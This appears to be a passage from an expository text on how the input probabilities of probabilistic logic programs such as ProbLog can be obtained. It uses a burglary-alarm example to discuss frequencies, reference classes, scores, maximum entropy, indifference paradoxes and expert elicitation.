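One of Suppes's examples is a bread distributor who has to place an order the evening before, without knowing whether it will rain. Ordering 700 loaves brings a profit of $21 in any weather. Ordering 800 brings $19 if it rains and $24 if it doesn't, and ordering 900 brings $17 or $26.50. If r is the probability of rain, the average profits are:

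- 700 loaves: 21
- 800 loaves: 24 − 5r
- 900 loaves: 26.5 − 9.5r

The largest order is best if r is below 0.556, the middle one if r is between 0.556 and 0.6, and the smallest if r is above 0.6. If a distributor orders 900 loaves, we can therefore infer only that r is below 0.556, because a choice among a few options limits a belief to a range without fixing its exact value.

Savage's sixth axiom removes this limitation by requiring that the possibilities can be divided into pieces as small as necessary. Savage justified it by imagining a coin that the person believes is fair for any number of flips. Ten flips have 1,024 equally probable results. If the owner thinks a burglary is more probable than a set of ten of these results but less probable than a set of eleven, the owner's degree of belief lies between 0.0098 and 0.0107. More flips would narrow the range.

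Suppes argues that this axiom is not a requirement of rationality, because it concerns what a person's surroundings contain. A requirement of rationality should still hold when some possibilities are removed. If a voter ranks three candidates and one dies, the order of the other two should stay the same. But if we remove the coin, the sixth axiom fails, even though the person reasons no worse than before. A patient deciding whether to have major surgery is not irrational for failing to compare the risk of death with a series of coin flips. Suppes also doubts that an exact belief exists before it is measured. People construct a belief when someone asks them a question, and a slightly different question can produce a different belief.

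In the discussion of the paper, Cedric Smith pointed out that physicists define absolute temperature in terms of ideal heat engines but measure it with a thermometer, which the theory justifies. Lindley replied that anyone can imagine a point chosen at random in a square, and that this gives a standard of uncertainty as easy to make as any other standard of measurement. He had found this useful for management problems in medicine. The reference lottery, a technique for questioning experts, also relies on comparisons with a standard of this kind.

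Suppes answered that physical measurement comes with a theory of error, so it would be odd to accept approximate measurements of weight but insist on exact beliefs. This seems right, and neither reply contradicts it. The owner can always choose a number, as Cheeseman maintains, but 0.01 may be only a convenient point in a range of values that fit the owner's beliefs equally well. Suppes proposed recording upper and lower probabilities instead.

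### Birds in general and one bird

A distinction associated with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern separates statistical statements, such as "Ninety per cent of birds fly", from statements of degree of belief, such as "Tweety, who is a bird, probably flies". A biologist can check the first statement by counting birds in the actual world. Tweety either flies or does not, so the proportion of birds identical to Tweety that fly can only be 0 or 1. A probability of 0.9 that Tweety flies therefore has to describe someone's uncertainty about which possible world is the actual one.

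The step from the statistic to the belief is called direct inference. Cheeseman recommends it when suggesting that "most birds fly" be used as evidence about whether a particular bird flies. According to Kyburg, if an individual belongs to class G, and a proportion r of the members of G have property F, then the probability that this individual has F is r, provided that nothing else we know about it is relevant. But we always know something else about the individual, which may be relevant. If we know that Tweety is a penguin, for example, we can no longer use the proportion of all birds that fly.

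A ProbLog programmer can skip this step without noticing, by writing a single rule:

```
0.9::flies(X) :- bird(X).
```

The 0.9 looks like a statistic about birds, but the program uses it as a probability for each individual. As in the program for a street of houses, each one gets its own independent fact. Suppose Tweety is one of ten birds on an island. The same 0.9 could express at least three different states of affairs:

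| what 0.9 means | probability that Tweety flies | the same, after seeing another bird fly | probability that all ten fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly nine of the ten birds fly | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0 |
| each bird flies independently with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| either all ten fly (probability 0.9) or none does | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

ProbLog now calculates the middle row. It gives a probability of only 0.387 to the statement that exactly nine of the ten birds fly, so a programmer who typed 0.9 because nine of the ten fly has not encoded that fact. The difference is smaller in a population of thousands, because the proportion that fly will almost certainly be close to 0.9.

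The last row reflects ProbLog's original definition. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced the language in *ProbLog*, where they defined the number on a clause as the probability that the clause belongs to a randomly sampled program. Taken literally, this means that the sampled program either contains the rule about birds, and all ten fly, or lacks it, and none does. A programmer who asks only about Tweety will get 0.9 in every case and won't notice the problem.

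### One house in two classes

Even good statistics may not determine an individual's probability, because the individual belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Kyburg gives the example of Tom, a miner and a Baptist. Miners survive the year with a frequency of 0.917 and Baptist miners with 0.950. A well-known rule, which Kyburg credits to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are statistics. By this rule, Tom's probability of surviving the year is 0.950.

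Reichenbach's rule does not help when neither class contains the other. Suppose burglars broke into 100 of a town's 10,000 houses, which gives the program's base rate of 0.01. They broke into 20 of the 1,000 houses near the railway station, a rate of 0.02, and into 10 of the 2,500 houses with a dog, a rate of 0.004. The owner has a dog and lives near the station. There are 250 houses like that, but nobody has recorded how many of them had a burglary.

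The records allow any number from none to ten, so the rate for such houses could be anything from 0 to 0.04. If having a dog and living near the station are independent among the houses with burglaries, we should expect 20 × 10 / 100 = 2 burglaries among the 250, a rate of 0.008. The choice matters a good deal once the alarm rings:

| class used for the base rate | base rate | burglary, given the alarm |
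|---|---|---|
| all houses | 0.01 | 0.603 |
| houses near the station | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| houses with a dog | 0.004 | 0.376 |
| both, assuming independence | 0.008 | 0.548 |
| both, highest rate the records allow | 0.04 | 0.862 |

A programmer might hope to avoid the choice by entering both statistics as rules:

```
0.02::burglary(X) :- near_station(X).
0.004::burglary(X) :- has_dog(X).
```

ProbLog treats these as two independent causes of burglary and combines them with noisy-or. For the owner's house this gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.996 = 0.0239, which is higher than either rate, so in this program having a dog makes a burglary more likely.

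Collecting separate records for the 250 houses would fix the immediate problem, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. If there were two burglaries among the 250 houses, one more would raise the rate from 0.008 to 0.012. Adding further details, such as the type of lock, would soon leave only one house in the class.

The difficulty remains if the number is read as a degree of belief. The owner no longer has to find the one correct class, but still has to decide how strongly to believe that there is a burglary given both statistics, and the records do not determine that either.

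### Scores used as probabilities

Some input probabilities began as neither frequencies nor beliefs. They are scores: numbers between 0 and 1 that someone designed for ranking things. ProbLog's first application was link discovery, the search for unknown connections in a network, such as one between a gene and a disease. The year before ProbLog appeared, Toivonen and colleagues in Helsinki had published a method for weighting the edges of biological networks. Sevon, Eronen and colleagues (2006), in *Link Discovery in Graphs Derived from Biological Databases*, built a graph with about two million nodes and seven million edges, and gave each edge a weight that was the product of three factors:

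weight = reliability × relevance × rarity

Reliability is the investigator's degree of belief that the database is right about the connection. Sevon and colleagues suggest 0.9 for entries from Swiss-Prot, a protein database, and 0.5 for entries from a computer-annotated database. Relevance is how much this type of connection matters to the investigator's question. Rarity lowers the weight of edges at nodes with many neighbours, since an article that mentions every human gene reveals little about any one of them. A node with n neighbours gets a rarity of (n + 1)^−α, where the investigator chooses α. Sevon and colleagues call this an "ad hoc formula". Each edge takes the square root of the rarity of the nodes at its two ends.

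For example, an edge in the middle of a path might have reliability 0.9 and relevance 0.8, and connect a node with 3 neighbours to a node with 24. If α is 1, the rarity of the edge is √(1/4) × √(1/25) = 0.1, and its weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. If researchers then discover 75 more neighbours for the second node, the weight falls to 0.036, although the evidence for this connection is as good as before. If the investigator had set α to 0.5, the original weight would have been 0.228.

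Sevon and colleagues state that such a weight is a probability only if its three factors are the probabilities of three independent conditions, all of them necessary for the edge to exist. Reliability could be one of these probabilities, but relevance is hard to interpret this way, because whether two proteins are connected does not depend on what an investigator wants to know. We could instead read the weight as the probability that an edge is both real and useful for the question at hand. That reading better explains why the factors are multiplied, but we would still have to show that the weights match how often investigators find such edges useful.

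Scores can be useful without being probabilities. In *Biomine*, Eronen and Toivonen (2012) describe a later system that weights edges by type, reliability and informativeness, and they test how well it predicts which nodes will be connected in future. A good ranking does not show that the scores are correct as probabilities. Replacing every weight with its square root would leave the single paths in a network in the same order, but a path with probability 0.04 would then have probability 0.2, and ProbLog's answer to a query would change too.

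Neural networks that classify images produce scores of a similar kind. A network computes a raw score for each possible label, and a function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, whatever the network has learned. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "truck", "car" and "kiosk" become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the raw scores would leave the order unchanged but raise the softmax output for "truck" to 0.867.

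Azzolini and colleagues discuss a drone that watches roads for broken-down vehicles and passes such confidences to a reasoning program. They warn that even carefully calibrated scores may be neither frequencies nor degrees of belief. This warning seems too strong if the calibration works. If 80 per cent of the objects given a confidence of 0.8 have the predicted label, then 0.8 is a frequency among objects with that score. It may still be the wrong frequency for a particular object, such as a truck half hidden by snow.

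Azzolini and colleagues suggest that a frequency can also come from the network's confusion matrix, a table that compares its labels with the true ones on a set of test images. If the network labelled 200 test images "truck" and 150 of them really showed trucks, the program can use 0.75 as the probability that any object with that label is a truck, even when the network's confidence is 0.95. This raises a reference-class problem for the drone too, because the 0.75 applies only to roads where trucks are about as common and as easy to recognise as in the test images.

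## Deriving the numbers from a principle

Counting burglaries requires records, and a well-founded degree of belief requires evidence. An owner with neither could still complete the alarm program if a general principle fixed the probability of things nobody knows anything about. Premise 2 of the objection would then matter little. Cheeseman used such a principle, the principle of indifference, wherever evidence was lacking.

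### Indifference and maximum entropy

The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, so each face of an unfamiliar die gets 1/6. But people often know a little, for example that a die lands on six a quarter of the time, which gives them a reason to treat the faces differently.

The maximum entropy principle extends indifference to such cases. The entropy of a probability distribution π over possible worlds ω is

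H(π) = −Σ π(ω) ln π(ω) (over all the worlds ω)

Claude Shannon introduced entropy to measure how much information a distribution leaves missing. A coin certain to land heads has entropy 0, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has entropy 0.325, and a fair coin has 0.693, the most that two outcomes allow. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, from all the distributions that fit the known probabilities, the one with the highest entropy. The usual reason, given by Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, is that a rational agent should add as few assumptions as possible to what it knows.

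If nothing is known about a die, entropy is highest when the die is fair. If a rolled six is known to have probability 1/4, entropy is highest when the other faces share the remaining 3/4 equally, at 0.15 each, which gives an entropy of 1.769. Giving a rolled five probability 1/4 as well, and the other four faces 1/8 each, would lower the entropy to 1.733.

Maximum entropy can also justify the independence assumption. Many distributions over the sixteen worlds of the alarm program agree with its four input probabilities. The one with the highest entropy makes the four facts independent.

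Some software applies indifference automatically. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, describe P-log, a language in which the programmer lists the possible values of an attribute and states probabilities for as many of them as they like. P-log divides the remaining probability equally among the other values:

default probability = (1 − α) / β

Here α is the sum of the stated probabilities and β is the number of possible values with no stated probability. In an example with two dice, the only stated probability is 1/4, for Mike's die landing on six. Each of that die's other five faces gets (1 − 1/4) / 5 = 3/20, and each face of John's die gets 1/6. A P-log program can therefore run even if the programmer states no probabilities.

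P-log also has rules for what is normally the case, as McCarthy and Hayes wanted. A programmer can write that an attribute has the value 1 unless circumstances are abnormal, in which case it takes one of three values, including 1, at random. The value 1 then has probability 1 until someone adds that circumstances are abnormal, and probability 1/3 afterwards. Nobody has to estimate these probabilities, but a telephone call that *normally* succeeds would be treated as certain to succeed until someone reported a fault.

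### The alarm program with every number at 0.5

Each of the four facts in the alarm program is either true or false, so an owner who knew nothing else about them would give each a probability of 0.5. Each of the sixteen worlds would then have a probability of 1/16. The alarm rings in seven of them, so P(alarm) = 7/16, or about 0.44. Five of those seven contain a burglary, so P(burglary given alarm) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

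If the program covers one night, this owner expects burglars on half of all nights and a ringing alarm on 44 per cent of them, about 160 times a year. The ringing would also be much weaker evidence of a burglary, multiplying the odds by 0.625 / 0.25 = 2.5, compared with 150.1 in the original program. A probability of 0.5 is far too high for a rare event, even though it looks neutral.

A defender of maximum entropy would answer that the owner must include what they know. If the owner knows only that the alarm rings with probability 0.0149, maximum entropy spreads that probability evenly over the seven worlds with an alarm and the rest evenly over the nine silent ones. The frequency of alarms is now correct, but three of the nine silent worlds contain a burglary, so the probability of a burglary on a given night is 0.339. The alarm rings in only 3 per cent of burglaries. The owner could correct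 this by adding the true burglary rate, then the reliability of the alarm, and so on, but the numbers would then come from the owner's knowledge rather than from the principle.

Indifference distorts the result less when only one number is missing. If trips_e is set to 0.5 and the other three facts keep their original values, the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.476, compared with 0.603 with the original 0.3.

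A deeper problem is that the results depend on how the programmer describes the situation. The programmer could divide burglaries by the way the burglar gets in:

```
0.5::by_door.
0.5::by_window.
burglary :- by_door.
burglary :- by_window.
```

The probability of a burglary is now 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although the owner has learned nothing about crime. In P-log the programmer could instead declare one attribute, the point of entry, with the values "none", "door" and "window". Each value gets 1/3, which makes the probability of a burglary 2/3. With the other three facts at 0.5, the three descriptions compare as follows:

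| description | burglary | alarm | burglary, given the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| burglary, true or false | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.714 |
| entry: none, door or window | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| by door, true or false; by window, true or false | 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.882 |

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, already knew this difficulty. Norton's *Why Not Bayes* retells his example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but if Ireland and Great Britain are grouped together as the British Isles, France gets 1/2. A rule of always using the most detailed description is hard to apply, because it is hard to say which description that is. For example, a door may be at the front or the back, and a burglar may force it or pick the lock.

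Adding an effect to a model can also change the probability that maximum entropy assigns to its cause. In an example without earthquakes, the alarm rings with probability 0.9 during a burglary and never otherwise. Maximum entropy assigns burglary a probability of 0.5 in a model that contains only burglary, but 0.581 in a model that also contains the alarm, even though nobody has observed whether the alarm rang. Whether the alarm rings is uncertain only during a burglary, so raising the probability of a burglary from 0.5 to 0.581 increases the total entropy.

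Rückschloß and Weitkämper describe this conflict between maximum entropy and the principle, defended by the philosopher Jon Williamson, that allowing for further unobserved effects should not change anyone's beliefs. Williamson resolves it by maximising entropy first for the causes and then for their effects, so burglary keeps its 0.5. The method requires knowing what causes what, and it does not solve the problem with doors and windows.

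### Wine and water

The mathematician Richard von Mises raised another paradox for the principle of indifference, using a mixture of wine and water. In Norton's version, a goblet contains between half as much and twice as much wine as water, and nothing else is known. The problem is to find the probability that there is less wine than water.

The ratio of wine to water lies between 0.5 and 2. If every ratio in this range is equally probable, the probability that there is less wine than water is the share of the range below 1, which is 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 0.5 and 2, and there is less wine than water when that ratio is above 1. If every value of this second ratio is equally probable, the probability is 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. Both ratios describe the same goblet. Norton points out that neither description is more detailed than the other, so a rule to use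 the most detailed one would not help.

Critics usually blame the principle of indifference for such contradictions. Norton considers the principle a truism, because support for two possibilities should not differ without a reason. In Norton's view the mistake is to assume that support always behaves like a probability. For the burglary, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone completely ignorant has no grounds for distinguishing "no entry", "entry by the door" and "entry by the window", so all three have the same support. Call it I.
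2. Combine the last two into "burglary". The same person has no grounds for distinguishing "no entry" from "burglary", so these two have equal support.
3. "No entry" still has support I. So "burglary" also has support I, exactly as much as "entry by the door" alone.

Repeating these steps gives the same support, I, to every statement that might be true or false. Only logical truths have more support, and only contradictions have less. The value I cannot be a probability, because the probabilities of exclusive possibilities add up. "Burglary" covers two of the three possibilities, so its probability would be I + I. That equals I only if I is 0, but then the three possibilities would add up to 0 instead of 1.

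Norton reaches the same result by considering negations. A person who knows nothing about a statement has as much support for it as for its negation. Each of the three possibilities would then have to get a probability of 0.5, and the probabilities would add up to 1.5.

If Norton is right, a completely ignorant owner cannot express that ignorance in ProbLog, because the distribution semantics works by adding probabilities. Norton accepts probabilities that physical facts justify, such as 0.5 for each side of a tossed coin, where the facts favour neither side. No comparable facts justify a probability for burglaries. Other researchers represent ignorance by a range of probabilities, which Norton regards as an imitation of a different logic.

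Objective Bayesians, such as the physicist Edwin Jaynes, hold that any state of information determines one correct prior. They can reply to Norton that complete ignorance is rare and that even the wine-and-water problem contains usable information. Nothing in the problem distinguishes wine from water, so the answer should stay the same if the two are swapped. This requires a probability of 1/2 that there is less wine than water. A prior uniform over the share of wine in the mixture, which runs from 1/3 to 2/3, meets this requirement, but a prior uniform over the ratio of wine to water, or of water to wine, does not.

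However, a prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the ratio does so too, and the two priors give different answers to other questions. The probability that the ratio of wine to water is below 1.5 is 0.800 with the first prior and 0.792 with the second. Symmetry therefore narrows the choice considerably but does not determine it. *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (2023) brings in Benford's law, which says that small leading digits are more common than large ones in many collections of measurements. This is information about the world that the original problem did not supply.

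Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers a different defence, arguing that a probability has meaning only within the set of outcomes it belongs to. The answers 1/3 and 2/3 then do not contradict each other, because they belong to different sets. By the same reasoning, 0.5 and 0.75 would both be correct for the burglary, each within its own program. This removes the contradiction but does not help an owner decide whether to call the police. Norton's general objection to objective Bayesians is that their rules for choosing one correct prior are arbitrary. The objection seems justified for burglaries, because no symmetry connects a night with a burglary to a night without one.

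### Probable probabilities

The laws of probability alone do not determine most unknown probabilities, as with the patient who has two positive tests. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock argues that some values are still so typical that we should expect them.

The argument starts by counting subsets. A set of 10,000,000 objects has subsets of every size from zero to ten million, but about 99 per cent of them have a size within 0.08 per cent of five million, because there are far more ways to choose about half of the objects than to choose very few or nearly all. Pollock proves that the same concentration around one value occurs when some proportions are already known, and extends the result to infinite sets of physically possible cases. He therefore considers it reasonable to expect the typical value unless there is information to the contrary.

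One of the results concerns a statement P and two pieces of evidence, Q and R. Let r be prob(P given Q), s be prob(P given R) and a be the base rate of P in the wider population. Then the expected value is:

prob(P given Q and R) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

In one of Pollock's examples a disease has a base rate of 0.1, and a positive result on either of two tests raises its probability to 0.4. For a patient who tests positive on both, the formula gives

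0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.144 / 0.18 = 0.8

Bayes' theorem gives the same value under the independence assumption that led to 0.82 for the earlier patient. What Pollock adds is a reason to expect that independence. (For the earlier patient Pollock prints 0.875, which is the formula's value for a base rate of 0.5, not the stated 0.6.)

For the house near the station whose owner has a dog, the formula likewise selects 0.008, the rate found earlier by assuming independence.

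These results depend on known base rates. With an assumed base rate of 0.5 for the rare disease, the formula would have given 0.31, so two positive tests together would count for less than a single positive test. Pollock objects to Dempster's rule, another method of combining evidence, for this reason, since it in effect always uses a base rate of 0.5. The method can therefore extend existing statistics but is a poor substitute for them.

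Pollock does have a principle for probabilities about which nothing is known. Their expected value is 0.5, because most subsets of a large set contain about half of its members. Applied to burglaries, this again implies one every other night, on average.

The weak point in both examples is the assumption that the case at hand is typical. Counting every subset equally is reasonable for a property drawn at random from all possible ones, but people do not choose what to name or measure at random. They have a word for burglary partly because burglaries are unusual. Medical tests for the same disease often detect the same protein, and if two tests do so without error, the second positive result adds nothing and the patient's probability stays at 0.4. A doctor who knows about the protein has to withdraw the estimate of 0.8, as Pollock intends, but one who does not will keep using 0.8 when the probability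 is 0.4.

Pollock also restricts the inference from typical cases to "projectible" properties, roughly those from which we can generalise. He admits that nobody has a good analysis of what makes a property projectible, and assumes without argument that these inferences meet the condition.

### Priors on quantified sentences

McCarthy and Hayes doubted that anyone could attach suitable probabilities to sentences with quantifiers, such as "All ravens are black". Indifference about each raven makes this harder. If each raven is black with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the probability that ten are all black is about 0.001, and for infinitely many it is 0. No evidence can raise a prior of 0. Even after a million ravens, all black, the next would still have a probability of 0.5 of being black. The 0.9 in the rule about flying birds has a similar effect, since the probability that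 n birds all fly is 0.9ⁿ, which also shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, looked for priors without this defect. They work in higher-order logic, which is rich enough to express ordinary mathematics, and assign probabilities directly to sentences. Besides the usual laws of probability, they impose two conditions:

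- **The Gaifman condition**, after the logician Haim Gaifman: the probability of "everything has property F" is the limit of the probability that the first n things all have F, as n grows. The list has to include everything the language can name. This prevents a prior from reserving some probability for an exception that has no name.
- **The Cournot condition**, after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot: every sentence that could be true has a probability above 0. Hutter and colleagues apply this only to sentences that can be true without depending on unnamed things.

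They prove that a prior satisfies both conditions exactly when it can confirm every such general statement, in the sense that the statement's probability approaches 1 as favourable instances accumulate without an exception. The main step is short. If all ravens are black, then the first n are, so:

P(all black given the first n black) = P(all black) / P(first n black)

The Cournot condition keeps the numerator above 0. The Gaifman condition makes the denominator shrink towards the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1.

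This can happen quickly. For example, a mixture might assign probability 0.01 to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, and 0.99 to the hypothesis that each raven is black independently with probability 0.5. The probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.244 after five black ravens, 0.912 after ten, and 0.9999 after twenty.

Hutter and colleagues show that priors satisfying both conditions exist for the whole language by constructing one. They list all the sentences that could be true in the required sense. For each sentence, they choose an interpretation that makes it true, and they give the interpretation for the i-th sentence a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true, so the tenth sentence has a probability of at least 1/110.

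This answers part of the worry from 1969, because probabilities for quantified sentences can be consistent and can respond to evidence as they should. But nothing determines the order of the list. Moving "All ravens are black" from tenth to thousandth place lowers its guaranteed minimum probability from 1/110 to about one in a million. Observing enough black ravens will make up for a low starting probability, but the method does not specify how many are enough.

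Evidence may also fail to separate rival generalisations. "All ravens are black until the year 2100 and white afterwards" could be true, so it also gets a positive prior. Every black raven observed before 2100 supports this generalisation and "All ravens are black" equally, so until then the ratio of their probabilities keeps its prior value.

A programmer also cannot simply run the construction on a computer, because building the list requires determining which sentences could be true, and no algorithm can do that for every sentence of such a language. When some probabilities are already known, Hutter and colleagues fill in the rest with a method related to maximum entropy, choosing the distribution that adds the least information to a prior. They point out that "as uninformative as possible" has no absolute meaning here, so someone has to choose the prior first.

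## Asking experts

General principles don't determine the strength of trips_e, but a technician who has installed and repaired hundreds of alarms may have a fair idea of it. Elicitation is a procedure for getting a person to state a probability. In the alarm program, it could replace the owner's guess about earthquakes, the only input that no statistics or tests cover.

Psychologists have found that people, including experts, tend to give biased answers when simply asked to name a probability (Renooij, 2001, *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*). Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, therefore developed more careful ways of asking.

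### Three ways to ask for a probability

The quickest method uses a probability scale, a line with a few numbers printed along it. The technician marks the line and the elicitor measures where the mark is. On a 20-centimetre line from 0 to 100, a mark 6 centimetres from the left means 0.3. The scale lets people think in visual proportions without having to write a number, which Renooij says experts dislike because a number suggests more accuracy than they can offer.

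The frequency format asks for a count instead of a probability. The elicitor might say, "Imagine 100 earthquakes strong enough to feel in this house. How many of them would set off the alarm?" If the technician answers 30, the probability is again 0.3. It takes people little effort to notice how often things happen, so they may be able to answer from memory without having consciously counted. The wording also makes the condition clear, so people are unlikely to confuse the share of earthquakes that set off the alarm with the share of alarms caused by earthquakes.

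With a reference lottery, the technician never has to state a number. The elicitor describes two imaginary lotteries with the same prize. In one, the technician wins if the next earthquake sets off the alarm. In the other, the technician wins by drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, and the elicitor decides how many are red. Since the prizes are equal, the technician should prefer whichever lottery seems more likely to pay out. The elicitor changes the number of red balls until the technician has no preference:

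| red balls in the bag | technician prefers | so the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | the bag | below 0.5 |
| 10 | the earthquake | above 0.1 |
| 40 | the bag | below 0.4 |
| 20 | the earthquake | above 0.2 |
| 30 | neither | about 0.3 |

The last row is the indifference point, so trips_e gets probability 0.3. A real technician might be just as indifferent at 25 or 35 red balls, as Suppes's doubts about exact beliefs suggest. The probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.645 if trips_e is 0.25 and 0.565 if it is 0.35.

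Lotteries are also slow. At five choices per number, a network that needs 900 probabilities would require 4,500 choices.

### How the answers go wrong

Some errors come from an expert's interests. A technician employed by the manufacturer may overstate the probability of trips_b out of loyalty, or understate it for fear of blame if an alarm fails. Renooij calls these motivational biases and says elicitors can often overcome them by explaining that they want an honest assessment, not a promise.

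Cognitive biases are harder to remove because they come from shortcuts that people use without noticing. One shortcut is to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes make the news more often than car crashes, so people overestimate the danger of flying and underestimate the danger of driving. A homeowner whose neighbour had a break-in last week may overestimate the burglary rate for the same reason.

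Another shortcut is anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting it, usually too little. Suppose the technician has just given 0.9 for trips_b and then estimates the probability of an earthquake. The technician may adjust down from 0.9 and stop at 0.5, but would have said 0.3 without the earlier number in mind. The program's answer then falls to 0.476, as it did when the 0.5 came from the principle of indifference.

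Overconfident experts give likely events probabilities that are too high and unlikely events probabilities that are too low. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman's commentary on early diagnostic software, describes junior doctors in an emergency department who were more than 90 per cent confident in their diagnoses, although fewer than 60 per cent of those diagnoses were correct. If an overconfident technician changed trips_b from 0.9 to 0.99 and trips_e from 0.3 to 0.1, the program would give 0.833 for a burglary. Almost all of the increase comes from trips_e, since changing that number alone gives 0.820.

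People also neglect base rates. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a man called Dick, supposedly picked from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description mentioned Dick's age, marriage and ability but nothing that suggested either profession. Participants should have given a probability of 0.3 that Dick was an engineer, but their median answer was 0.5.

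A probabilistic program gives some protection against this mistake. If the owner asked the technician directly how probable a burglary is when the alarm rings, the technician might think of the alarm's reliability and answer 0.9. The program needs the base rate and the reliability as separate inputs, which it combines using Bayes' theorem. Similarly, the product rule prevents the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In another Tversky and Kahneman experiment, participants thought Linda, a politically active woman, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Neither rule can correct a biased input, though.

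Renooij recommends dividing the work into five stages: choosing and motivating the experts, training them, preparing the questions, holding the interviews, and checking the results. In training, experts practise on events with known frequencies and learn how far off they were. To limit overestimation, the elicitor prepares a question about the opposite event. For example, if a technician says that 30 earthquakes in 100 would trip the alarm and later says that 50 would leave it silent, the technician has to reconsider one of the answers, because the two numbers should add up to 100.

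Renooij also advises telling experts that there are no right or wrong answers, because worry about being "correct" makes them less willing to cooperate. This may calm an anxious expert, but it is only partly true, because a score such as the one Dickey described can still show that an opinion matches events poorly. That check is often impossible, because a network may include variables that no one observes directly, such as an early spread of cancer cells.

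### A network for cancer of the oesophagus

All three methods failed in a project at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, described in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002). The project's Bayesian network was meant to help doctors tailor treatment to individual patients with cancer of the oesophagus. The institute treats about 80 of these patients a year. Doctors had been choosing treatments from a standard protocol based on a few facts about the patient. Three quarters of the patients responded well, but a quarter developed complications.

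Two of the institute's cancer specialists supplied the medical knowledge. They settled the variables and arrows in 11 interviews, answering questions such as "What could cause this effect?" The complete network has more than 70 variables and over 4,000 probabilities. The team first worked on the part that determines the stage of the cancer, which sums up how deeply the tumour has grown into the wall of the oesophagus and how far it has spread. This part has 39 variables and needs 900 probabilities.

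Hardly any of the medical literature was usable, although there had seemed to be plenty of information at first. Articles often reported how common a symptom was among people with a disease but not among people without it, and the network needed both. Many probabilities were in the wrong direction, as in the HIV example. For instance, articles gave the share of patients who smoke instead of a smoker's risk of the cancer. Nobody had published probabilities for stages of the disease that doctors cannot observe. The patients in a published study often differed from the institute's own, or the article did not describe them well enough to tell.

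Hospital records could not supply the probabilities either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. The team collected the records of 156 patients, with about 15 findings each on average, and judged these too few to estimate hundreds of probabilities. They kept the records to test the finished network, which left the two specialists' own knowledge as the source of the probabilities.

van der Gaag and colleagues began with a horizontal scale marked 0, 50 and 100. The specialists said that it gave them "very little to go by". They also had to mark several probabilities on the same line, such as how likely a patient was to be able to swallow solid food, puréed food, liquids only or nothing. This produced a spacing effect, because people tend to arrange marks in a pleasing pattern. Evenly spread marks at 20, 40, 60 and 80 would look tidy, for instance, but they add up to 200 per cent,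 although exactly one of the four outcomes must be true.

The team had written the questions in mathematical notation, with a vertical bar between the event and its conditions. The specialists kept confusing the two sides of the bar, even after several interviews. Putting the questions as frequencies removed the notation, but the specialists then could not picture 100 patients who all had a polypoid tumour (one that bulges from the wall like a polyp) that was more than 10 centimetres long and encircled the oesophagus, because so few such patients exist.

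Lotteries worked no better. The specialists found it hard to imagine gambling on such rare events, and sometimes found it unethical when the event was a patient's illness. Van der Gaag and colleagues think more training would have prevented some of the problems, but the method would still have taken far too long for thousands of probabilities. By then the team had spent over a year, on and off, trying methods without success.

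### Words and numbers on one scale

The method that finally worked puts each question in ordinary words. One question asked the specialists to consider a patient with a polypoid tumour less than 5 centimetres long, and to say how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer of the oesophageal wall but gone no further. Beside each question was a vertical line with seven numbers and seven verbal labels:

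| label | number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The labels came from four small studies. One group of people listed the expressions they normally used for probabilities, and another put the seven most common ones in order. In the third study, people judged how close each pair of expressions was in meaning, which let the researchers space the expressions along a line from 0 to 100. In the fourth, people made the same decisions whether they received a probability in words or in numbers.

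van der Gaag and colleagues printed the words near the numbers but not exactly level with them, because they did not intend the words as translations. This turned out to be wise. The two specialists rarely told a patient that anything was impossible and said "improbable" when they meant 5 per cent or less. If the elicitors had accepted only words and converted them with the table, they would have recorded 15 per cent, at least three times what the specialists meant.

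The team grouped questions about the same situation on sheets that the specialists could spread out on a table. The specialists answered the easiest questions first, then divided the remaining probability among the rest. They discussed each case until they agreed on a mark. They were more likely to think in words when unsure of an answer. As the interviews went on, they moved from circling the labels towards writing their own numbers.

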